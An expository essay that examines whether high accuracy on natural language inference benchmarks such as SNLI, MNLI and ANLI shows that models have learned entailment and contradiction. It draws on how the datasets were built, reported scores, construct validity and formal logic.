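# Does high accuracy on natural language inference benchmarks show that models have learned entailment and contradiction?

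## The inference task, its benchmarks and the scores models reach

In natural language inference (NLI), a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It has to take the premise as true and give the hypothesis one of three labels. *Entailment* means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* means that the premise rules it out, and *neutral* means that the premise does neither. Many researchers use the name recognising textual entailment (RTE) interchangeably with NLI.

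Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, gives an example from one of the large datasets. The premise is "A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog." It entails that a woman is on the phone, and it contradicts the hypothesis that a woman is sleeping. The hypothesis that a woman is walking her dog has the label neutral, since nothing in the premise settles whose dog it is or what the two are about to do. (One could object that a woman who is standing is not walking. Objections of this sort turn out to matter.)

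The best language models now choose the same label as human annotators on about nine in ten pairs from the best-known NLI test sets. Researchers disagree about whether such scores are evidence that a model has learned entailment and contradiction, two logical relations that are basic to most accounts of meaning. Much of the disagreement stems from how people produced the sentence pairs.

### Building the benchmarks

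Linguists wrote the earliest collection, FraCaS, by hand between 1993 and 1996. It covers nine areas of semantics, such as plurals, comparatives and quantifiers (words like "every" and "most"). AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) count 346 problems in it, each with one to five premises and a question to answer with yes, no or don't know. The collection is large enough to test a system but far too small to train one.

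The PASCAL RTE challenges, competitions that began in 2005, had a more practical aim. The organisers took sentence pairs from existing applications, such as question answering and machine translation, and annotators marked whether the first sentence entailed the second. In one pair, the premise that capital punishment is a catalyst for more crime does not entail that capital punishment deters crime. According to Poliak, the organisers told annotators in the first guidelines to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain. The early rounds used two labels, and the organisers added a three-way version in 2008. These sets were also small, with fewer than a thousand examples each.

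Neural networks needed more, and in 2015 Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, supplied it. Their Stanford corpus, SNLI, has 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, each saw the caption of a photograph without the photograph. "Using only the caption and what you know about the world", they had to write three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" the instructions offered these models:

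- definitely true: "There are animals outdoors."
- might be true: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- definitely false: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The original caption became the premise and the three new ones became hypotheses, each labelled according to the request that had prompted it, although the workers were not asked about logic. This method produces equal numbers of each label and many short, natural sentences, but hypotheses written on request tend to contain cues to their labels.

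Bowman and colleagues collected four more labels for each of about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set. A label with at least three of the five votes became the "gold label", the answer against which they scored models. About 2% of these pairs had no such majority, so the researchers excluded them from the evaluation.

Photo captions describe visible scenes, so they rarely involve tense, belief or possibility. To cover more of the language, Williams, Nangia and Bowman built the MultiNLI corpus (MNLI, 433,000 pairs), which they present in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Its premises come from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government reports, travel guides, fiction and the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 387 workers received nearly the same instructions as before. For each premise, a worker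 wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect, again relying on their knowledge of the world. The training data covers only five of the genres. The test set has a "matched" half from those five and a "mismatched" half from the other five.

For *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked people to write hypotheses that would fool a model. Each writer received a short passage and a target label. The instructions described the labels as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and "neither definitely correct nor definitely incorrect" given the passage. After submitting a hypothesis, the writer saw the model's probability for each label and tried again until the model erred or the attempts ran out (five in the first round, ten later). Other people then checked the writer's label.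 Between rounds, the researchers trained a stronger model, partly on the new examples. The three rounds produced about 163,000 training pairs and 3,200 test pairs.

The resulting examples are trickier than those based on captions. One passage describes the German industrialist Eduard Schulte as among the first to warn the Allies of the Holocaust, and the hypothesis states that he was the only one. The correct label is contradiction, but the model predicted neutral. Williams, Thrush and Kiela classified the development items by hand in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* and found that 41% of first-round items depended on numbers, often dates and ages, compared with 20% of third-round items. The change of sources explains some of the drop, and the retrained models had probably become harder to fool with numbers.

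Each ANLI round's development and test sets contain only items that the round's model got wrong. That model and its close relatives therefore score low by design, so ANLI is a poor measure of how often such models fail on ordinary text.

### Accuracy, and two kinds of system

Systems are usually scored by accuracy, the share of items on which the system's label matches the gold label. With three equally common labels, random guessing gets one third right. Always choosing the most common label does little better, at 34.3% on SNLI and about 36% on MNLI. On RTE, which has two labels, either strategy gets around half right. A score of 60% is therefore well above chance on MNLI but close to it on RTE.

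Two kinds of system produce these scores. BERT and its successor RoBERTa are encoders, networks that turn a text into a set of numbers representing it. Their developers first train them to fill in missing words in large amounts of unlabelled text. To fine-tune an encoder for NLI, researchers add a small output layer with one value per label and continue training on labelled pairs, adjusting the network's weights to reduce its errors. An encoder fine-tuned for MNLI has been trained on some 393,000 examples of what the workers meant by each label before it is tested.

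A large language model (LLM) generates text of any kind and usually does NLI without special training, from a prompt that contains the sentence pair. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) follow the two sentences with the question "Does the premise entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or neither?" and ask for a one-word answer. Where they have access to the model's probabilities, they take the most probable of the three answer words as its answer; otherwise they read the reply. Such a test is "zero-shot" if the prompt has no solved examples and "few-shot" if it has a handful. The model's weights don't change in either case.

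A very small model can get practically all of its skill at NLI from fine-tuning on labelled pairs. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026), a model with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and no NLI training scored 34.3% on SNLI, which is chance. A fine-tuned system that was built on the same model and receives the sentences as graphs reached 89.7%.

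### Scores from 2015 to 2026

Bowman and colleagues' baselines on SNLI included a classifier using word and word-pair features, which reached 78.2% accuracy, and an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sentence word by word, which reached 77.6%. Within about two years, the specialised network ESIM had raised the figure to 86.7%. The same design reached only about 72% on MNLI, which was intended to be a harder test.

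Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, report MNLI scores of 86.7% for the larger BERT in 2018, then 90.2% for RoBERTa and 92.2% for T5, a fine-tuned model that writes its label out as text, in 2019. The later encoder DeBERTa reached 91.1%. On SNLI, RoBERTa scored almost 93% by the time Nie and colleagues released ANLI. On ANLI's three rounds, RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 47.6%, 25.4% and 22.1%, the last two below chance. Adding ANLI's own training data raised the scores to 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4%.

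LLMs then displaced encoders as the leading models, and developers mostly stopped reporting NLI results. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that GPT-3 was the only major LLM whose release paper gave an NLI score, a low one on ANLI. They tested six open models from the Llama and Mistral families, all base models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Zero-shot accuracy was poor on nearly every benchmark. Adding one solved example to the prompt improved it sharply, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples. Even the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, stayed below 70% on the hardest round of ANLI. The small instruction-trained models that Dikaios and colleagues tested scored from 50% to 81% on MNLI, each at its best prompt setting.

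Talman and Chatzikyriakidis published the most recent broad comparison in November 2026. They tested the LLMs zero-shot, and the ANLI column shows the average score across the three rounds.

| System | Kind | MNLI (%) | RTE (%) | ANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | fine-tuned encoder | 87.8 | 70.8 | 56.1 |
| OLMo 3 32B | LLM | 89.3 | 90.6 | 61.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | LLM | 88.8 | 87.0 | 51.4 |
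| Qwen3.8-27B | LLM | 88.9 | 91.3 | 75.2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | LLM | 67.2 | 80.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | LLM | 81.5 | 80.1 | 71.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | LLM | 80.7 | 85.6 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | LLM | 74.2 | 88.5 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | LLM that reasons before answering | 71.8 | 88.8 | 77.9 |

The RoBERTa row combines scores from a base-size model, fine-tuned separately for MNLI and for RTE, and from the larger model that Nie and colleagues trained on ANLI and other data. Grok 4.7's scores come from only 400 items per task, so they could easily be a few points off.

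The table also leaves out the newest models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear to have no published MNLI or ANLI score. In November 2026, Dikaios and colleagues still described NLI results for contemporary LLMs as scarce, since developers now prefer broader tests of knowledge and reasoning. The 78% score on ANLI therefore doesn't show the limit of what AI systems can do.

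### Why a general model can trail a small trained one

On MNLI, five of the eight LLMs in the table score below a far smaller fine-tuned encoder. This is less odd given that the score depends on more than skill at inference.

Fine-tuning teaches an encoder where a particular group of workers drew the line between "definitely correct" and "might be correct", whereas a prompted LLM has to infer that line from the word "entail". Madaan and colleagues reviewed 40 MNLI predictions scored as errors for the largest Llama model and found some room for interpretation in every one. In one pair, the premise is that you could annex Cuba "but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The gold label is contradiction. The model answered neutral, as did 31 of 100 people who labelled the pair for another study, so its answer is hard to call a failure of logic.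 Forty items from one model is a small sample, however, and the researchers themselves judged what counted as ambiguous.

Some of the shortfall comes from a preference for one answer. Muse Glimmer gave the same label to 63% of the MNLI items, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so for 52%, although each label is correct for only about a third of them. A model can give higher entailment scores to the real entailments and still lose many points because it scores one label too high on all pairs. Fine-tuning itself removes this preference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis correct for it after scoring, by subtracting each answer's average score before they pick the highest. The preference cannot explain the whole shortfall, because GPT-4o gave its most common answer to just 38% of items and still scored six points below RoBERTa. Solved examples do not always help either, since five of them changed the MNLI scores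 of the two OLMo models by no more than two points.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested the eight LLMs on new pairs, with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and hypotheses written by two other LLMs. They kept only pairs whose human labels matched the intended label. All eight LLMs scored between 93% and 100% on the new pairs. Grok 4.7, which scored 71.8% on MNLI, scored 98.2% on new pairs written in MNLI's style. The new pairs are easier, partly because the selection removed disputed ones, so the comparison cannot show how much of the MNLI shortfall comes from labelling conventions. But the high scores make it unlikely that the shortfall comes from a general inability to draw such inferences.

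ANLI reverses the order. GPT-4o scores 71.4% there without any special training, and the RoBERTa model that trained on ANLI's own examples scores 56.1%.

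## The argument from high accuracy to a learned concept

To conclude from an accuracy of 90% that a system has learned the concepts of entailment and contradiction, one needs four premises:

1. The labels in the benchmark record entailment and contradiction.
2. A system cannot reach high accuracy, or is unlikely to, without using those two relations.
3. What the system does on the test set, it also does on other sentence pairs.
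4. A system that does this has learned the concepts.

If the labels record something looser, such as what a caption makes likely, a perfect score shows mastery of that instead. If some other feature of the data predicts the labels, a system can score well by using that feature and ignoring the logic. Premise 3 is needed because a skill that worked only on photo captions wouldn't count as a concept. Researchers can check this premise fairly directly, for example with HANS, a set of pairs on which simple word-matching rules often give the wrong answer. Premise 4 is more philosophical. People could hold that sorting pairs correctly is enough to have the concept, or that it also takes consistency between answers or the right kind of process inside the system.

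The argument is open to different doubts for fine-tuned encoders and prompted LLMs. An encoder's training and test pairs come from the same collection process, so a quirk that gives away a label in the training data probably does so in the test data too. For encoders, then, premise 2 is the most open to doubt. A prompted LLM has not been trained on such pairs, unless its training text included the benchmark, so its successes are harder to attribute to quirks of one dataset. But its MNLI score is often lower, and the argument requires a high score.

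### Why the benchmarks' makers expected success to require understanding

Bowman and colleagues held that entailment and contradiction are "central to all aspects of natural language meaning", from single words to entire texts, and that nearly all questions about meaning reduce to questions about what entails or contradicts what in a context. On this view, knowing what "sibling" means is largely knowing that anyone with a brother has a sibling and that an only child has none. A system that correctly identified such relations across a wide range of sentences would then capture most of what those sentences mean.

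Williams and colleagues went further, and their claim is the best support for premise 2. They wrote that success at NLI requires a model "to fully capture sentence meaning", including both word meanings and how grammar combines them. The model has to handle quantifiers, tense, belief, ambiguity, modality (words like "should" and "must") and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). For example, "The committee managed to approve the plan" entails that the committee approved it, but "The committee had to approve the plan by Friday" arguably doesn't, although the two sentences share most of their words.

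Williams and colleagues also preferred NLI to other tasks that depend on understanding because it requires little else. A translation system has to understand a sentence and then build a new one, so it is hard to tell which step went wrong. Because an NLI system only has to pick one of three labels, they expected any model that understands sentences well to succeed with little extra effort, and any model that doesn't understand them well to fail "on at least some typical examples".

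That last prediction is weaker than premise 2, since a system can fail on some typical examples and still get 90% right. It also concerns NLI as a task, whereas a score comes from a particular dataset. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) draw on a distinction between defining a task by a description and defining it by a collection of inputs and correct outputs. Doing everything that the description of NLI covers may require understanding language, but it doesn't follow that doing well on 10,000 pairs based on photo captions does too. Williams and colleagues themselves judged SNLI not demanding enough to be a good test of understanding.

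Bowman and colleagues did offer some evidence that training on SNLI teaches more than SNLI. They reasoned that if the training forces a network to represent what scene descriptions mean, the network should adapt easily to another inference dataset. They chose SICK, a set of 9,840 pairs with stricter labels. An LSTM trained only on SICK's own 4,500 training pairs reached 71.3% accuracy, and one trained first on SNLI and then on SICK reached 80.8%. The SNLI training had clearly taught the network something useful. Before it saw any SICK training data, however, the SNLI-trained network scored just 46.7%, and it labelled more of the neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral. The researchers suspected that subtle differences in the labelling instructions were to blame. So the result gives some support to the idea of a transferable representation, and rather less to premise 3, which requires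 success on the new pairs without further lessons. (An LSTM from 2015 is also a poor guide to what later systems can do.)

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same problem much earlier with tests of intelligence and personality. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) use "construct" for an attribute, such as anxiety, that investigators cannot observe directly but assume affects test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports conclusions about that attribute.

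In their main example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but not for someone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety. The test might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also take the news badly. To choose between these explanations, the investigator works out what else should be true under each. If the test measures anxiety, its scores should also correlate with other people's ratings of how tense the student is, and with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking. If it measures ambition, its scores should correlate with vocational aims. Cronbach and Meehl imagine correlations of 0.45 with the tension ratings, 0.55 with the disruption from shocks, and practically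 none with vocational aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. They call the web of expected relations around a construct its "nomological network".

Test accuracy is enough to show that an encoder predicts workers' labels, a claim like the one about sweating palms. The claim that the encoder has learned entailment is more like the one about anxiety, because there are competing explanations for the same accuracy. We can test these explanations against each other by finding cases where their predictions differ.

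Cronbach and Meehl also argue that if coaching raises pupils' test scores but not the quality of their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. Fine-tuning is a very thorough form of coaching, so we would want evidence that it also improves a model's inference outside the benchmark. They describe a test of data interpretation on which scores depended partly on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the item was about. Some LLMs show a similar bias on MNLI, favouring one label regardless of the sentence pair.

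Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that validity belongs to an interpretation of a test's scores, not to the test itself. MNLI could therefore be a good measure of how closely systems match crowd workers' judgements but a poor measure of whether they have the concept of entailment. The two main threats to validity that Messick names are "construct underrepresentation", in which the test covers too little of the property being measured, and "construct-irrelevant variance", in which something else affects the scores.

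Irrelevant influences can push a score either way. Difficult prose in a history exam makes weak readers look worse at history than they are. Clues in the wording of the questions make people look better, and so does having seen the material before. NLI has examples of all of this:

- **Too little coverage:** SNLI contains hardly any tense, belief or modality.
- **Scores too high:** a word in the hypothesis gives away the label, or an LLM has met the test items in its training text.
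- **Scores too low:** an LLM draws the line between entailment and neutral in a different place from the annotators.

Therefore, neither a high score nor a mediocre one proves whether a model has learned the concept.

Messick points out that people can dispute what counts as irrelevant. In NLI, the main dispute is over world knowledge. In one SNLI example, the premise that a race car driver leaps from a burning car is labeled as entailing the hypothesis that a driver is escaping danger. Making that inference requires knowing that fire is dangerous. Anyone who takes entailment to be a matter of logic and word meaning will regard that knowledge as irrelevant, but the SNLI workers were told to use what they knew about the world. Cronbach and Meehl similarly noted that two people who mean different things by "aggressiveness" cannot agree on whether a test measures it.

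### The idea in machine learning

According to Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, computer scientists mostly check whether a model predicts well on examples outside its training data, and often forget the gap between a construct and the quantity that stands in for it. In one of their examples, American health programmes used models to find the patients who most needed extra care. Many of these models predicted future costs instead, on the assumption that costs reflect needs. But Black patients had had less access to care, and so had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs. In one model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. More accurate predictions of cost would not have helped. NLI accuracy also measures how well a model predicts a stand-in, the label, so it can't by itself show whether the label is a good stand-in for entailment or contradiction.

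A natural check is to compare several tests of the same capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) requires two patterns: scores on benchmarks for one capability should rise and fall together, and the correlations should also distinguish that capability from others. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with another measure creates a false sense of security if that measure hasn't been validated either. This is a problem for NLI because the hypotheses in SNLI and MNLI were collected in nearly the same way, so a model may do well on both because of a weakness they share.

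Raji and colleagues applied the idea to GLUE, a collection of language tasks widely used to measure general language understanding. Four of its tasks, including MNLI and RTE, are inference tasks. GLUE's makers asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether existing models left room for improvement. They did not base the choice on a theory of what understanding consists of. Raji and colleagues conclude that good results across GLUE do not show that a model solves any of the tasks by understanding the language. Their conclusion does not rule out that some models do understand it.

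The practice has not improved much since. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers were fairly generous about what counted as evidence of validity, yet only 53% of the articles gave any. 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. SNLI and MNLI are too old to be in the sample, but the reviewers' verdict on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, applies to them fairly well. The reviewers found GSM8K a generally valid test of such problems, and asked for more clarity when people talk about "logical reasoning".

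### How far a high score should move one's belief

Some invented numbers make premise 2 more precise. Suppose there are only two possibilities. Either a system works out the relation between the sentences ("inference"), or it relies on cues, surface features that predict the label without being what makes it correct. Before seeing the score, someone thinks the two equally likely. The system then scores 90%. By Bayes' theorem,

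odds after the score = odds before × P(score given inference) ÷ P(score given cues).

Suppose the probability of such a score is 0.9 if the system uses inference and 0.6 if it uses cues. The ratio is 1.5, so even odds become 3 to 2, and the probability that the system uses inference rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If the probability of the score under cues is only 0.05, the ratio is 18 and the probability of inference rises to about 0.95. The same score is stronger evidence of inference in the second case because cues are less likely to produce it.

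The conclusion also depends on the prior probability. A sceptic who starts with a probability of 0.2 that the model is doing inference ends up at about 0.27 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. People can therefore reasonably disagree about the same leaderboard, but a test that models cannot pass by using cues would bring their estimates much closer together.

A second benchmark adds little evidence if it contains the same cues as the first. A system that did well on the first will then almost certainly do well on the second, however it works, so belief stays near 0.6. If the two results were independent given how the system works, another likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise belief from 0.6 to 0.69.

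Nobody knows the exact probabilities for real benchmarks, but there is reason not to set the probability that a model relying on cues would score highly close to zero. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) recall in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that models could often predict the labels in popular NLI datasets from one of the two sentences alone. Choosing between inference and cues is also too simple, because a system may use inference on some pairs and cues on others. In that case, the useful question is how much of the score comes from each.

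### The charge of thin coverage

Even a high score achieved without cues might reflect only a small part of inference. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2019), in *What Kind of Natural Language Inference are NLP Systems Learning*, argue that people reason in many ways and that the large benchmarks capture few of them. Much reasoning with quantifiers, for example, is not about any particular scene, and they ask what photograph would have the caption "all men are human". They also find that the benchmarks contain none of the strict logical reasoning that makes up most of FraCaS. One FraCaS problem states that a Scandinavian won the Nobel Prize and that every Swede is Scandinavian, and asks whether a Swede won it. The answer is "don't know", and reaching it requires tracking exactly what "a" and "every" allow one to infer.

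SNLI's standard is looser. In one example, the premise describes a man selling donuts at a world exhibition, the hypothesis describes a woman drinking coffee in a small café, and the label is contradiction. Both sentences could be true of two different people, so the label makes sense only if we assume that they describe the same scene and that the man and the woman would have to be the same person. A lawyer could not make that assumption when reading a contract. Lawyers and ordinary speakers also don't always agree on what a sentence allows. In a legal text, "Three representatives are needed" allows four, but in casual conversation it usually means exactly three.

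Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis doubted that one system could easily meet both standards. They had built a logic-based system that scored 83% on about half of FraCaS, and they thought adapting such a system to SNLI was nearly hopeless. If they are right, "inference" may cover several skills, and a score on one is weak evidence about the others.

Part of the criticism is too strong. They write that neither SNLI nor MNLI contains inference from world knowledge of the kind found in RTE. This is hard to reconcile with the burning race car example, or with the report by Williams and colleagues that MNLI hypotheses rely heavily on such knowledge. They also grant that MNLI goes beyond particular scenes. One of its pairs has no accompanying picture and includes a conditional, an exception and a "probably". The premise is that anyone who needs a certain book has probably left it too late, unless they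 are about to take an SAT or GRE. The hypothesis is that it's never too late, unless you're about to take a test, and the pair is labeled a contradiction.

A defender of the argument can also accept the objection and make a narrower claim. Perhaps a high score shows that a model has learned contradiction as it applies to everyday descriptions, but not that it can handle contracts or syllogisms. This is a fair reply, but each restriction brings the conclusion closer to the original observation that the model does well on pairs like those in the benchmark.

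This criticism has less force for LLMs. An encoder probably fails to learn what a benchmark's training pairs leave out, but an LLM has learned from a vast range of text, including logic textbooks and legal documents. Thin coverage limits what can be inferred from an LLM's MNLI score, but not what the LLM may have learned, which other tests could measure. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis wrote in 2019 about neural networks trained on NLI data, so extending their pessimism about strict reasoning to current LLMs would require new evidence.

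### Is entailment the wrong target?

Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, quote Bowman and colleagues' statement that entailment and contradiction are central to all aspects of meaning, and call the importance of the two relations "overstated". They argue that entailment and contradiction are key concepts in mathematical proofs, but that people in conversation are mainly trying to make sense of what the other person means. If someone says that the boy is depressed and then that the boy is not depressed, listeners rarely accuse the speaker of contradiction outside a logic class or a heated argument. They may infer that the doctors disagree, or that the boy is sad at the moment but not clinically depressed. A test that rewards the label "contradiction" could therefore underestimate a model that understands language as people do and overestimate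 one that doesn't.

This objection mostly fails against the four premises. They lead to the conclusion that a model has learned the concepts of entailment and contradiction, and a model could have learned both even if they mattered little to conversation. The objection is stronger against the further inference that a model with these concepts understands language, which the benchmarks' creators also wanted to draw.

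The example of the boy may even support the older view. The listener presumably looks for a second sense of "depressed" because the two sentences, taken at face value, cannot both be true. If so, the listener has to notice a contradiction in order to explain it away. Weissweiler and colleagues accept that recognising "necessary and plausible inferences" is an important part of understanding. Lee and colleagues go further and state, citing work by Merrill and others, that how well a model predicts the next word depends on its implicitly modelling entailment. That would make entailment important for LLMs whether or not anyone tests them on it, but it would not show that a benchmark's labels measure what the models have learned.

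The objection is stronger when applied to context. Bowman and colleagues wrote that questions of meaning reduce to entailment and contradiction "in context", but an NLI item consists of just two sentences, with no speaker, purpose or surrounding conversation. Annotators have to fill in the rest, for instance by assuming that both sentences describe the same photograph. A model that assumes a different context can lose points without making a mistake about what follows from what.

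## What entailment and contradiction mean in logic and in the labels

The argument that high accuracy shows models have learned entailment and contradiction assumes that the labels record those relations. Logicians define both terms strictly, but the benchmarks' makers gave their workers everyday instructions, so working out which relations the labels stand for takes some care.

### Entailment by form and by content

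A premise strictly entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation in which the premise is true. Neither sentence has to actually be true. "All Germans are childcare workers and all childcare workers are fingerprint collectors" entails "All Germans are fingerprint collectors", because the second sentence would be true in any situation where the first was.

This example comes from *A Philosophically-Informed Contribution to the Generalization Problem of Neural Natural Language Inference*, by Gubelmann, Niklaus and Handschuh. It is valid by form, because the inference would still hold if we replaced the three groups with any others. They contrast it with the inference from "Peter's marital status is that of a bachelor" to "Peter is unmarried", which is valid by content. The second inference is just as safe, but it depends on what "bachelor" and "unmarried" mean.

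Many logicians count only formal entailment as logical consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives the example that if Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son, Peter must be Greg's cousin. Many philosophers deny that this inference is deductively valid, since it depends on family concepts. NLI researchers do count such inferences as entailments, which is sensible for their purposes because a test of sentence meaning can hardly leave out word meanings.

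It is harder to say which situations count as possible. Many philosophers hold that water is H₂O in every possible world. If so, "The glass contains water" can't be true while "The glass contains H₂O" is false, but someone who knows only what the words mean couldn't work this out, because it took chemistry to discover. A similar problem arises with everyday examples in NLI. The SNLI driver who leaps from a burning car is escaping danger in any ordinary situation, but perhaps not in a film stunt with harmless flames. Whether the label "entailment" is strictly correct depends on whether the stunt counts as one of the possible situations.

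### Defeasible inference

An inference is defeasible if the premise gives good reason to believe the hypothesis but doesn't guarantee it. Gubelmann and colleagues give the example of inferring from wet streets that it has rained. If one then learns that a cleaning crew has just passed through, the wet streets are no longer much reason to believe it rained.

Adding a fact to the premise cannot undo a strict entailment. If the hypothesis is true in every situation where the premise is true, it is also true in every situation where both the premise and the added fact are true. Strict entailments also form chains: if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. Defeasible inferences do not always form chains. For example, "Tweety is a penguin" entails "Tweety is a bird", which is a good reason to think that Tweety flies, but "Tweety is a penguin" is no reason to think so.

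*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that some NLI pairs depend on implicature, which is what a speaker suggests but doesn't strictly say. "Some of the guests left" suggests that others stayed, but the speaker could add "in fact, they all did" without contradiction.

The instructions for SNLI and MNLI appear to require strict entailment, since the workers had to write something "definitely" true or correct. Gubelmann and colleagues argue that MNLI nevertheless focuses on defeasible reasoning. They point to premises such as "how about any matching programs", which cannot entail anything because it is a question and so cannot be true. In another pair, the premise is "have I not said to you all along that I have no proofs", and the hypothesis is "I've always had the proof that he did it." The intended label is contradiction,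 but both sentences could be true if the speaker was lying.

These examples show that some MNLI labels are not strict, but they don't show what most of the pairs are like. The question doesn't fit the defeasible account any better than the strict one, because a question cannot be true and so can't be a reason to believe anything. In a later survey (2024), the same three researchers and a fourth, Katis, concluded that SNLI and MNLI are best understood as aiming at deductive validity, another name for strict entailment. The two conclusions are compatible if the instructions were meant to produce strict labels but the workers sometimes produced looser ones.

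Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, consider the strict definition impractical, partly because people usually can't know whether something is true in all possible worlds. They can sometimes know this without checking each world, as with the fact that bachelors are unmarried. The paper also gives an example where the strict and everyday answers differ. Given that a woman is cutting a tomato, a logician would label the claim that she is slicing it neutral, since she might be cutting it into squares. Most people would probably choose entailment, though some would not, and such pairs are one source of disagreement between annotators.

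### Contradiction and neutrality

Two sentences strictly contradict each other if they cannot both be true in any possible situation. Philosophers distinguish two kinds of contradiction in this sense. "He is happy" and "He is not happy" are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true. "He is happy" and "He is sad" are contraries, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, can both be false. NLI benchmarks label both kinds "contradiction". A model may therefore predict the label correctly even if it cannot infer whether the falsity of one sentence would make the other true.

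De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) use a looser definition in *Finding Contradictions in Text*. They wanted software to find conflicting reports, so they counted two sentences as contradictory if they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" are contradictory under this definition, although both could be true if each sold the other a boat.

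Taken literally, this means that "Ann won the lottery" contradicts every sentence, including itself, because it is extremely unlikely to be true at all. The natural fix is to ask how likely the hypothesis is given the premise, but then contradiction can hold in only one direction. If Ann bought a lottery ticket, she almost certainly did not buy the winning one, so "Ann bought a lottery ticket" contradicts "Ann bought the winning lottery ticket". In the other direction, the second sentence entails the first. Strict contradiction is always symmetric, because it means that the two sentences cannot both be true.

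Strictly, a pair is neutral if the hypothesis could be either true or false when the premise is true. The premise "A dog is outside" is neutral towards the hypothesis "A Labrador is outside" because the dog could be a Labrador or a poodle. The neutral label covers every pair that is neither entailment nor contradiction, so it includes several kinds. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) lists pairs on unrelated topics, pairs whose hypothesis is more specific than the premise, and pairs in which something about the context of use blocks the inference. A model could recognise each kind by a different method and still label them all neutral.

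### Why the material conditional fails

*Reverse-engineering NLI* (Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) compares three ways of writing these definitions as formulas to determine precisely which relations the three labels can encode. Below, p stands for the premise, h for the hypothesis and ¬ for "not".

The simplest candidate is the "if" of elementary logic, the material conditional. The formula p → h is false when p is true and h is false, and it is true in every other case. Wang and colleagues used it in 2019 to define entailment as p → h and contradiction as p → ¬h. A neutral pair would then be one for which neither formula is true, and no such pair can exist:

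1. For the pair to be neutral, p → h has to be false. This happens only if p is true and h is false.
2. The formula p → ¬h also has to be false. This happens only if p is true and ¬h is false, which means that h is true.
3. So h would have to be both false and true.

About a third of SNLI's pairs are labeled neutral, so the labels cannot have this meaning. Under this definition, a pair is also both an entailment and a contradiction whenever the premise happens to be false, because both conditionals are then true. If both sentences happen to be true, the premise entails the hypothesis even when the two are unrelated. These problems arise because the material conditional depends only on what is actually the case, while entailment is about what could be the case.

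### Two definitions that use possibility

Modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, can express the strict definitions above in symbols. The symbol □ means "in every possible situation" and ◇ means "in at least one possible situation". Entailment is the strict conditional □(p → h), which means that no possible situation makes the premise p true and the hypothesis h false. Contradiction is □(p → ¬h), where ¬ means "not". A pair is neutral if ◇(p ∧ h) and ◇(p ∧ ¬h) are both true, where ∧ means "and".

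The three labels cover every pair of premise p and hypothesis h. If a pair is neither an entailment nor a contradiction, then p is true and h false in some possible situation, and both are true in another, so the pair is neutral. But the labels can overlap. The premise "This triangle has four sides" is true in no possible situation, so there is no situation in which it is true and the hypothesis false, and none in which both are true. It therefore both entails and contradicts every hypothesis.

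A similar problem arises in logic with sentences about things that don't exist. On the modern analysis, "All unicorns have horns" means only that there is no unicorn without a horn. Since there are no unicorns, this is true, and so is "No unicorns have horns." Traditional logic avoids this result by assuming that at least one thing of each kind under discussion exists, an assumption known as existential import. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Square of Opposition* explains which logical relations fail without it.

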